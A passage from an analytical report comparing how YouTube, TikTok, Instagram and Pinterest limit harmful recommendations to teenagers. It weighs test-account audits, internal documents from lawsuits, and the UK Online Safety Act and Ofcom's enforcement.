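TikTok has a limit much like YouTube's, which both companies call dispersion. It began spacing out similar videos in 2021, two years before YouTube. Instagram relies more on keeping some subjects away from teenagers altogether. Pinterest now lets parents reduce how much AI-generated content it recommends to their teenagers.

| Platform | What it limits | For whom | Automatic or optional | Evidence of effect |
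| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | Repeated videos in six named categories and some unnamed themes | Viewers it treats as under 18 | Automatic | Outside tests, none of which isolates the limit |
| TikTok | Repeated videos on some subjects, including extreme dieting | No age stated | Automatic | Outside tests, none of which isolates the limit |
| Instagram | Sensitive subjects, and anything beyond a PG-13 film | Teen accounts | Automatic | Internal figures on exposure, but not on the rating |
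| Pinterest | AI-generated content | Teenagers whose parents use the control | Optional | Too new to judge |

### TikTok's spacing

In *Measuring Risk*, the companion to their paper on YouTube, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compare what TikTok and Meta told the EU with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment lists several kinds of video that the platform disperses, including diet and exercise videos that verge on the extreme, sexual material involving adults, and "mental health narratives". YouTube has never named the last of these as a category, though it may be one of the "mature themes" that YouTube doesn't specify.

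As Chapman and Steinberg describe it, TikTok's spacing isn't tied to teenagers' accounts. If it applies to everyone, it would have a large advantage over YouTube's limit because it would reach a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date. It would also reach 19-year-olds, whose risk of eating disorders is no lower than it was at 17.

TikTok also keeps videos made by anyone under 16 out of its main feed, For You. This is similar to what researchers asked YouTube to do in 2019, which was to stop recommending videos of children. TikTok's rule depends on the account holder's age, so TikTok doesn't have to judge what a video shows, but the rule doesn't cover videos of children that parents post from their own accounts.

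TikTok users who dislike their feed can reset it, and TikTok then starts learning their tastes from scratch. This could help a teenager who has lost interest in dieting videos, but TikTok will soon recommend them again to one who still pauses on every one it shows.

### Instagram's film rating

Instagram hides some sensitive subjects from teenagers, and in 2025 it modelled the limits for teen accounts on PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents some material may not suit children under 13. Parents know roughly what that rating means, but not what a "dispersion model" is.

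A film rating applies to one work at a time, however, while YouTube's limit applies to the number of videos. A workout video with no nudity or swearing would pass as PG-13, even if it were the viewer's fiftieth that evening. Instagram's approach should work better than YouTube's for a video that harms a vulnerable viewer the first time they see it, provided that the rating excludes it, and worse for videos that do harm only through repetition, but a platform could easily use both approaches.

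Meta also demotes some material for users of all ages. It told the EU that it doesn't amplify low-quality, objectionable or particularly sensitive posts, even when its rules allow them, and that it limits the visibility of sensitive topics in search. YouTube hasn't announced a similar search restriction on the videos its repeat limit covers.

### Pinterest's control for parents

In November 2026, Pinterest redesigned its parental controls so that parents can reduce the amount of AI-generated content in a teenager's recommendations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*). The new page also has a passcode and settings for autoplay and notifications. YouTube still doesn't let parents block AI videos.

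Pinterest's control sorts content by whether AI made it, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A parent who uses the control to reduce AI content will remove an AI picture of a kitten but leave a real photograph of a dangerously thin model. The control may help more with unrealistic standards of beauty, since AI can produce bodies that nobody has. Pinterest also has to recognise AI images, which people manage only about half the time.

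This protection has no effect until a parent finds and uses it, although Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, said the company's protections for teenagers were "built in, not bolted on".

### How many people use optional protections?

Very few people turn on an optional protection. Chapman and Steinberg collected these figures, several of them from reports by the plaintiffs' experts.

| Feature | On by default? | Share using it |
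| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok's daily screen-time reminders | Yes | 77–91% of users |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok's sleep reminders | No | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| Instagram's break reminders | No | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram's parental supervision | No | 0.38% of young US users |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button | No | 0.029% of users |

The last figure may be 100 times too low. It comes from a table that also lists the use of Instagram's parental controls as 0.0038%, but another passage in the same expert's report gives 0.38% for supervision in the same month. The table may show fractions mislabeled as percentages. If so, about 2.9% of users pressed "Not Interested" during the six months, which is still a small share.

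If parents used Pinterest's control at the same rate as Instagram's supervision, it would affect 0.38% of teenagers. The rate on Pinterest may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for the control to affect most teenagers.

Lack of interest explains only part of this. In TikTok's surveys, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools to manage their time, but only 37% knew such tools existed. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings. Meta launched its break reminders as an option even though it had predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use them.

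High use of a default setting shows only that people left it on. TikTok measured how long users watched its videos telling them to take a break, and found that 91% watched for less than five seconds. YouTube did not measure this for its own reminders.

### What TikTok and Meta knew

TikTok tested its screen-time tools by giving them to some users and not others. The tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to an expert report that Chapman and Steinberg cite. TikTok's leaders had decided in advance to accept a drop of up to 5% in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users, and product managers tracked the tools to make sure the drop was no larger. YouTube has not published a similar experiment on its repeat limit.

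The most active tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. For someone at that level, a 5% reduction is 12 minutes. A tool meant to stop teenagers watching for four hours a day could therefore count as a success even if they still watched for three hours and 50 minutes. TikTok also acknowledged in an internal document that minors lack the executive function to control their own screen time, yet its plan for the EU relied largely on tools that left that control to them.

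A repeat limit would stay under such a ceiling more easily than a screen-time tool. In the earlier estimate, spacing out videos on YouTube reduced teenagers' total viewing by only 0.44%. A company that wants to protect its viewing time therefore has less reason to weaken a repeat limit.

TikTok has also estimated that people form a habit of using the app after watching 260 videos, NPR (2024) reported from documents in the American states' investigation. But Chapman and Steinberg found that the lawsuits had not yet revealed much about the spacing of similar videos, the measure closest to YouTube's.

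Meta's internal figures are more informative about recommendations. According to one presentation, bullying, suicide and self-injury, and violence were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. The outside test of YouTube found a similar pattern, with 13-year-olds' accounts getting more harmful videos than 18-year-olds' accounts. Neither result explains the difference. Teenagers may see more bullying because their classmates post it, and the ranking may add to that.

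The school districts suing Meta say another document let engineers keep a ranking change that made safety worse by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population. Chapman and Steinberg say this suggests that Meta tolerated more risk for teenagers. The looser limit may instead have an innocent statistical reason, because measurements from a smaller group vary more by chance and a tight limit would raise more false alarms. Even then, Meta could have applied the same limit to teenagers by running longer tests on them.

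Meta also counted how often its recommender connected children with adults who might abuse them. YouTube has never disclosed a comparable count. According to the districts, Instagram recommended the accounts of adult "groomers" to nearly 2 million minors over three months in 2023, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. Meta's count suggests that YouTube could produce a similar figure for the videos of children that it began demoting in 2019.

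In the EU, Meta reported totals instead. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 6.8 million posts under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and its systems found 98.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage leaves out every post that Facebook missed, so it isn't a success rate. If its systems found 99 posts that broke the policy, a user reported one more and another 900 stayed up, the figure would still be 99%.

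Meta and the other companies reply that the plaintiffs chose which documents to release, and that the companies have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence and interpretations. That is a fair reason to be cautious about any single quotation. Many of the documents are also old or undated, and most describe American users.

### CCDH's test of TikTok

On 19 November 2026 CCDH published *The Looks Trap*, a study of what TikTok recommends to boys who worry about their looks. Researchers created six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland, and scrolled through the For You feed for two hours. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest press account in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts*.

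The accounts showed anxiety by pausing on and liking certain videos. These included harmless workouts, general videos about "looksmaxxing" (an online trend in which young men try to improve their appearance by any means), and videos promoting starvation diets or cosmetic surgery. They also included videos about suicide and self-harm, according to Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026).

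Harmful looksmaxxing videos appeared on TikTok within eight minutes. Some promoted "bone smashing", which means hitting the face in the hope that it will heal into a better shape. By the second hour, seven in ten of the recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's own rules. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* that harmful looksmaxxing recommendations tripled from the first hour to the second. Recommendations about suicide and self-harm rose 19-fold. Five of the six accounts received at least one such post, and three received many towards the end.

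This test is better evidence about repetition than CCDH's YouTube tests, because the accounts kept their history. In the invented list of 20 YouTube recommendations, 14 came from categories that YouTube limits before any limit was applied, which is also seven in ten. TikTok says it interrupts repetitive viewing of some looksmaxxing content. Most posts in the feed were still about appearance despite any interruptions, although many may have been ordinary workout videos that TikTok doesn't try to space out.

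The 19-fold rise doesn't show whether TikTok would have moved a boy from workouts to self-harm without encouragement. The Center for Countering Digital Harm says the rise came after the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, so the accounts' behaviour changed over the same period, and a recommender that responds to likes will show more of what someone has begun to like. But a safeguard for vulnerable teenagers has to work even when they like harmful videos, and videos that break the rules shouldn't be on the platform at all.

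TikTok replied that the experiment didn't reflect how teenagers use the app, that six accounts can't represent all teenagers, and that parents can filter keywords. It is right that six accounts is a small sample. If three of the six are shown a run of self-harm videos, the true rate for accounts that behave this way could be from about 12% to 88%.

TikTok's objection to the accounts' behaviour is also partly right. The six accounts scrolled for two hours each and received 6,781 posts in total, or one every 6.4 seconds. That is about 1,130 posts per account, while the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. At that pace, each account received about 75 videos in its first eight minutes, most of a normal day's viewing, and more than 12 days' worth in two hours.

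But an internal analysis found that users whom TikTok judged to be under 15 spent an average of 1.74 hours a day on the app, so two hours is not unusual for a child. CCDH's accounts were new, so the eight minutes also give a rough idea of how quickly a reset feed might go wrong for a boy who kept using TikTok as before.

### Tests with less encouragement

Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, opened ten accounts for 13-year-olds and ten for people just over 18, all in Italy. They scrolled through 88 videos a day on each account for four days, waiting 10 to 20 seconds between videos and never liking any. They then used a language model to classify each video as harmful or not, based on its written description.

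The model classed a median of 2.3% of the younger accounts' videos as harmful, compared with 3.4% for the adult accounts. Two of the younger accounts were far above the rest, at about 14% and 25%. When the researchers searched for risky terms, about 28% of the results were harmful for both age groups. TikTok sometimes blocked searches for the English word "alcohol" on the younger account but returned results for the Italian "alcol", so at least one of its protections depended on the language.

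Xue and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats the two ages much alike, but their own manual check suggests otherwise. Three Italian speakers reviewed 100 of the videos, 50 from each age group, and found 26 harmful ones in the adult sample and 15 in the younger one. Because the samples are small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 41 percentage points, and it would be wider if it accounted for half of the videos coming from searches on just two accounts. TikTok's protections may have had an effect that the language model was too inaccurate to detect.

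Other researchers signalled an interest without seeking out anything harmful. Plan International UK, a charity for girls' equality, ran six TikTok test accounts for ages 13 to 16, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. It used the accounts for up to 20 minutes a day over five days and responded only to their imaginary owners' interests. TikTok still showed them looksmaxxing videos and appearance-rating tools. The charity also counted videos promoting the "stay-at-home girlfriend" as harmful, a much broader standard than TikTok's rules.

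Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that when teenage test accounts in France showed an interest in sadness or mental health struggles, depressive videos dominated their TikTok feeds within an hour, and videos romanticising suicide appeared within three to four hours. TikTok lists mental health stories among the subjects it spaces out, so this result is more direct evidence against the limit than the looksmaxxing test.

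### Is TikTok worse than YouTube?

The headline figures make TikTok look more than twice as bad as YouTube, but the tests differed in almost every respect.

| Test | Simulated viewer | What the account did | Who judged the videos | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH, YouTube, 2026 | Girl of 13 | Opened potentially harmful videos | Researchers | About 11% |
| CCDH, TikTok, 2026 | Boys of 13 | Liked appearance and self-harm videos for two hours | Researchers | About 25% in the second hour |
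| Xue and colleagues, TikTok, 2025 | Accounts aged 13 | Scrolled without liking | Language model | Median 2.3% |

The two TikTok results differ about elevenfold, far more than CCDH's results for TikTok and YouTube do. Both the likes and the way videos were judged must account for some of that difference. Human reviewers found 41 harmful videos in the Italian sample of 100, many more than the language model's rates would predict, so the model's 2.3% is probably much too low. The way CCDH ran its two tests could easily explain the gap between 25% on TikTok and 11% on YouTube.

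Even CCDH's two TikTok studies don't show a trend. In the 2022 study, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes*, test accounts saw a video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds. In the 2026 study, test accounts saw a video that broke TikTok's rules every 29 seconds. The 2022 figure includes videos that TikTok allows, and both figures depend on how fast the researchers scrolled.

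Real viewing histories avoid some of these problems. Movember's *Inside the manosphere* (2026) uses the TikTok histories of 142 young men, whose likes and scrolling speed were their own. Histories can't show what the same men would have seen with a limit switched off, but they could show how often long runs of similar videos occur.

CCDH could compare the platforms fairly by repeating its TikTok test on YouTube Shorts and Instagram's short videos, with the same ages, pattern of likes, number of videos and people judging them. It should count posts instead of minutes and add an adult account for each teenage one.

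## What does the law now require, and is this still self-regulation?

In Britain and the EU, the law now requires YouTube to protect children from harmful videos, but YouTube still designs most of the protection itself. It chooses the categories for the repeat limit, decides how many videos are too many and judges whether the limit works. Unlike in ordinary self-regulation, a regulator can question those choices and punish bad ones. Fines under the Online Safety Act can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, which for Google could mean many billions of pounds, as Citinewsroom notes.

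### Results, processes and designs

A law can require a platform to achieve a result, follow a process or build its service in a particular way. Section 12 of Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to "use proportionate systems and processes designed to prevent" children from encountering the worst material, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). YouTube could therefore recommend a banned video to a 13-year-old without breaking the law, as long as its systems were good enough. A law that required a result, such as no eating disorder videos in any child's recommendations, would be stricter, because every such video would be a breach. The harmful recommendations that CCDH found are evidence against YouTube's systems, but they don't prove a breach.

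Ofcom (2026) explained in March that under the Act, platforms must prevent children from seeing any pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also not push other harmful material, such as violence and dangerous challenges, to children in their feeds. The first rule is stricter and resembles removal or age restriction, while the second resembles demotion.

Neither rule is much like the repeat limit, which lets the first videos through. YouTube also limits some material, such as bad financial advice, that seems to fall outside what Ofcom describes. This supports YouTube's claim that some of its protections go further than the law.

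That advantage may shrink, because in October 2026 Ofcom recommended adding "body stigma" and "depression" content to the kinds of material that platforms must not push, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). If the government agrees, YouTube would have to do more than space out videos that shame people for their bodies. The rule's effect on body-comparison videos would depend on the definition of "body stigma", since a video can praise a perfect physique without insulting any other.

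Ofcom's codes of practice are more specific than the Act, with 50 measures on subjects including moderation, age checks and recommender systems. But a company can use other measures if it records how they meet its duties and how it has considered privacy and freedom of expression, according to Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026).

| Rule | What it requires | Type |
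| --- | --- | --- |
| Online Safety Act, section 12 | Proportionate systems designed to keep the worst material from children | Process aimed at a result |
| Ofcom's codes | 50 measures, or others that meet the same duties | Mostly design and process, with alternatives |
| DSA | Assessing and reducing risks to minors | Process |
| Australia's ban | Reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | Process aimed at a result |
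| Planned UK defaults for ages 16 and 17 | Autoplay and endless scrolling off, overnight curfew on | Design |

Sir Jeremy Wright, who as a minister helped to produce the plans behind the Act, defended its approach before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He argued that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. The spread of "looksmaxxing" videos supports his argument. The drawback of the Act's approach is that a regulator may need months to show that a recommender's design is inadequate, whereas it can check in minutes whether autoplay is off.

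In 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued guidelines on protecting minors. It has also sent YouTube requests for information. Some American states have passed laws on the design of feeds for minors, and the industry has challenged such laws in court.

A recent ruling by the EU's highest court may also affect recommenders. Sites that host other people's posts have some legal protection from liability for them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026), the court decided that a site doesn't lose this protection just by sorting posts with an algorithm, but may lose it by using algorithms to take editorial control in its own interest. A limit that protects teenagers but somewhat reduces viewing seems less likely to put that legal protection at risk than a ranking built to increase viewing, though the ruling was not about child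 safety.

### Ofcom's dispute with YouTube

Ofcom spent the first months of the new duties reading companies' risk assessments. It found that some companies had given weak reasons for rating their risks as low, and said it would expect the largest platforms to show how they check that their measures work, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. YouTube has published nothing to show how it checks whether the repeat limit works.

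On 12 March 2026 Ofcom wrote to YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and Roblox, demanding that they enforce their minimum ages, stop strangers from contacting children, make children's feeds safer and stop testing new products on children. It gave them until 30 April to reply.

YouTube replied that it was meeting these expectations and "in many areas, exceeding them". It said it had already put in place the protections that Ofcom's codes recommend, and that its own rules closely matched the Act's categories of harmful content. It added that it removes videos that break those rules, so they "cannot be recommended". It also cited the repeat limit and the quality principles, and argued that personal recommendations help children who can't yet spell or type well enough to search.

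The claim about removal is true only of videos that YouTube has found, and CCDH's test that summer found others. The letter also contains no figures on how often YouTube recommends harmful videos to children. YouTube referred instead to its answers to a separate Ofcom inquiry into recommenders, which it believed showed a "net positive for younger users".

In May, Ofcom (2026) announced that YouTube and TikTok had made no significant new commitments on feeds, and that the evidence suggested their feeds were "still not safe enough". Meta, by contrast, had promised to extend Instagram's film-style limits to Facebook. YouTube agreed to tell Ofcom whenever it updates its risk assessment because of a significant change, which the law doesn't require it to do. London South East reported that a YouTube spokesperson called the company's protections "industry-leading" and welcomed the news that other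 companies would soon adopt similar features.

Much of this disagreement arises because YouTube listed the protections it had built, while Ofcom looked at what children said they had seen. A company can adopt every measure in a code and still recommend harmful videos if its classifiers are poor or it doesn't know which viewers are children. Ofcom said its May report did not assess whether any company had complied with the Act, so "not safe enough" isn't a finding that YouTube broke the law.

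Ofcom used its legal powers to demand that YouTube, TikTok and Meta explain in detail how they keep harmful content from children. It is also considering whether to order an audit by an independent expert or to remotely observe the companies' systems in operation. Ofcom had earlier indicated that it would reserve these inspection powers for the most serious cases, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*. An auditor with access to YouTube's system could compare the ordinary ranking with the list a teenager sees.

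On 16 July Ofcom opened an investigation under section 12 into TikTok, not YouTube. Osborne Clarke reports that Ofcom also planned to begin regular tests that summer, using accounts set up for fictional 13- to 17-year-olds. A regulator can repeat such tests more often than a campaign group can, and can then ask the company to explain the results.

### What children say they have seen

In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory report on content harmful to children. It found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered such content during the first nine months of the duties, and no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe.

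Ofcom had published detailed figures in May from a survey that researchers run for it. The survey asks children aged 8 to 17 what they remember seeing, according to Ofcom's *Wave 2 technical report*, and Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content* gives the sample as 6,529. One round took place in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and the next in November and December, about four months after they began. The table also draws on STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*.

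| Children's answers | Before the duties | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw or heard harmful content in the past four weeks (ages 11–17) | About seven in ten | 73% |
| Came across it while scrolling a feed (ages 11–17) | 37% | 35% |
| Recalled content related to bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Recalled harmful content on TikTok | 44% | 53% |
| Recalled harmful content on Facebook | 38% | 31% |
| Told an adult about it | 10% | 15% |
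| Had been asked to prove their age online | 41% | 51% |

The companies had clearly acted, because more children were meeting age checks. But the checks had not reduced the share of children who saw harmful content. Ofcom considered the rise in bullying statistically significant, so the survey could probably have detected a fall of similar size in overall exposure.

It could easily have missed a fall in how often each child saw such content, however. The main figure counts a child who saw one harmful post the same as a child who saw 50. If posts arrive at random and a child sees an average of λ in four weeks, the chance of seeing at least one is

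1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose a platform cuts harmful recommendations to a third of their previous level, roughly what CCDH found on YouTube. A child who used to see an average of nine such posts in four weeks would then see an average of three, but their chance of seeing at least one would only fall from almost 100% to 95%. For a child who used to see an average of 1.5, that chance would fall from 78% to 39%. The survey would therefore show little improvement for the children who see the most harmful posts, though they may benefit most.

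The overall figure is also a poor test of any one company. Among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 36% recalled seeing it on YouTube, not counting YouTube Kids, which was fewer than on TikTok but slightly more than the 34% on Instagram. Many children named more than one service. If a third of those who named YouTube had seen harmful content nowhere else, removing every harmful video from YouTube would lower the overall figure only from 73% to about 64%.

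YouTube's own figure is more relevant. According to the Lisbon Council, it did not fall between the two rounds, and Facebook was the only major service whose figure did. This doesn't contradict CCDH's results, because its tests covered only eating disorder videos and were nearly two years apart. YouTube may have improved before the spring of 2025 or after December 2025, or on eating disorders but not on bullying.

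Ofcom calls feeds children's main route to harmful content, and feeds were the most common answer when it asked children how they had come across such content on one occasion. Only 1% had searched for it, Our Safer Schools (2026) reports. This supports limiting recommendations, even if search stays open. But nearly two-thirds of the children had come across the content some other way than scrolling a feed, such as while playing a game, and changing a recommender would not have prevented most of those cases. The October report did not establish that feeds were the reason exposure stayed level.

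Wright told the Lords committee that a lack of improvement might not mean the law had failed, because the harms keep multiplying. He may be right, but a survey that only compares children before and after the law can't show whether it limited growing harms or did nothing. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, made the stronger point that enforcement was only just beginning. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs that the regulator had spent a year and a half writing codes and was about to enter a phase of "achieving impact and compliance", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

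The situation is similar in Ireland, where the DSA applies. *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content* (Casey, 2026) reports on the annual findings of the charity CyberSafeKids.

### Did regulation cause the fall that CCDH found?

CCDH's Alexandra Johnson said the fall in harmful recommendations on YouTube showed that regulation has an impact. The group was more cautious elsewhere, saying that regulation and the platforms' own measures "may be improving online safety", as Howse reported. The cautious claim is easier to defend, because results for the American accounts improved about as much as for the European ones, even though neither the Online Safety Act nor the DSA covers the American accounts.

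The United States can serve as a comparison group. If British law had made YouTube safer in Britain in particular, the British figure should have fallen further than the American one. It fell from 25% to 10%, or 15 percentage points. If the American accounts in 2026 matched CCDH's average of about 11%, the American figure fell from 34% by 23 points. The extra fall in Britain was therefore

(25 − 10) − (34 − 11) = −8 points

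Britain improved by eight points less than the United States, though this is a rough estimate because the samples are small. The 95% interval runs from 29 points less to 13 points more, using the same allowance for clustering as before (ρ of 0.2) and 100 American recommendations in 2026. British law could have had a moderate local effect that the test was too small to detect, but nothing in the results suggests one.

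The DSA already applied to Google in November 2024, when a third of the recommendations to the Irish account were harmful. The law alone was evidently not enough to prevent this, though companies may respond only once they expect a regulator to enforce it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube made changes only where the law required them | Larger falls in Britain and the EU | Poorly |
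| YouTube changed the product worldwide because of legal pressure | Similar falls everywhere | Well |
| YouTube changed the product worldwide for its own reasons | Similar falls everywhere | Well |
| Chance | No consistent fall | Poorly overall, though possible for Britain alone |

The two best-fitting explanations predict the same results, so test accounts can't distinguish between them. The history of YouTube's measures gives some support to the explanation that it acted voluntarily. YouTube tightened its eating disorder rules in April 2023 and started the repeat limit in the United States that November. American law required neither step, and Britain's child protection duties took effect long afterwards.

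But YouTube had reasons to expect legal trouble. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, so the company had well over a year to prepare for the duties. The American accounts were outside the two laws, but YouTube faced lawsuits in the United States from families and school districts. If it protected British teenagers better than American ones, it would find that awkward to explain in court.

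Companies don't always extend protections worldwide. After Ofcom's letter, Snap agreed to new safeguards against contact from strangers, but they apply only in the UK. In 2024, YouTube was showing crisis panels in France and Germany but not in the rest of the EU. If YouTube had acted only to satisfy European regulators, it could have limited the change to Europe. It didn't, which suggests that the change cost little, that YouTube wanted it anyway, or that it feared American juries too.

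Snap's case is better evidence that regulators can change a product, because Ofcom demanded a particular protection and Snap then agreed to provide it in the UK. In LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*, Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator, also concludes that regulation continues to have an impact. Regulation may be changing what companies do even though children's exposure hasn't fallen. Wood's report calls for independent audits and for safety tests before companies launch high-risk services.

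A worldwide change at YouTube most likely caused the fall, and legal pressure is one of several plausible motives for that change. Internal documents showing when and why YouTube made it would be more useful than another round of test accounts. To measure the effect of future British rules, Ofcom could run identical accounts in Britain and in a country without those rules, starting before they take effect.

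### What bans for under-16s would leave for overrides to do

Governments are now moving from regulating recommendations to keeping younger teenagers off the services. Australia requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The firm calls the results mixed, and Citinewsroom reported in April 2026 that two-thirds of underage Australians still had access to social media. Several EU countries are considering bans anyway, with proposed age limits of 15 in Greece and Poland and 16 in Spain and France.

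The British government announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, covering YouTube and other platforms, and expected it to take effect in spring 2027. In July it added plans for 16- and 17-year-olds. Autoplay and endless scrolling would be off by default, and a curfew would run from midnight to 6 a.m., but teenagers could change these settings. YouTube already turns autoplay off for this age group, so the scrolling rule, which would affect the Shorts feed, would matter more than the autoplay rule.

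Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister five days after that announcement. He reportedly considers a ban a "critical first step", but by late July he hadn't commented on the defaults for older teenagers. The planned ban was still shaping Ofcom's work that summer. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom promised to give Parliament an assessment by the end of October of how services could check whether someone is over 16.

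A ban would replace the repeat limit only for teenagers who stop watching. The effect on the others depends on how they get around the ban.

| What a 14-year-old does after the ban | Does the repeat limit apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Watches without signing in | YouTube hasn't said that it does |
| Uses a parent's account | No |
| Passes as a 16-year-old | Yes |
| Passes as an adult | Only if age inference corrects the mistake |

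A ban could therefore leave some 14-year-olds less protected than they are now, unless governments also required platforms to apply their protections to every viewer who hasn't shown they are an adult.

A ban could also help the limit work for older teenagers. If YouTube had to use strong age checks to tell who is over 16, it could use many of the same checks to identify under-18s, and would rely less on inferring users' ages. Overrides would still be the main protection for 16- and 17-year-olds, who would keep their personalised recommendations.

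On 13 July 2026, an EU expert panel proposed that children from 3 to 13 use online services only under supervision, and that those from 13 to 18 use only services that are safe by design, with features such as limits on endless scrolling. The panel also wants companies to prove that their services are safe for minors, and age restrictions would apply until they did, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*. The European Commission's president promised a proposal after the summer.

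The panel's proposal to reverse the burden of proof would affect YouTube more than another list of required features would. A regulator now has to show that the repeat limit is inadequate, so YouTube gains little by testing it. Under the proposal, a company without test results could lose access to its teenage viewers.
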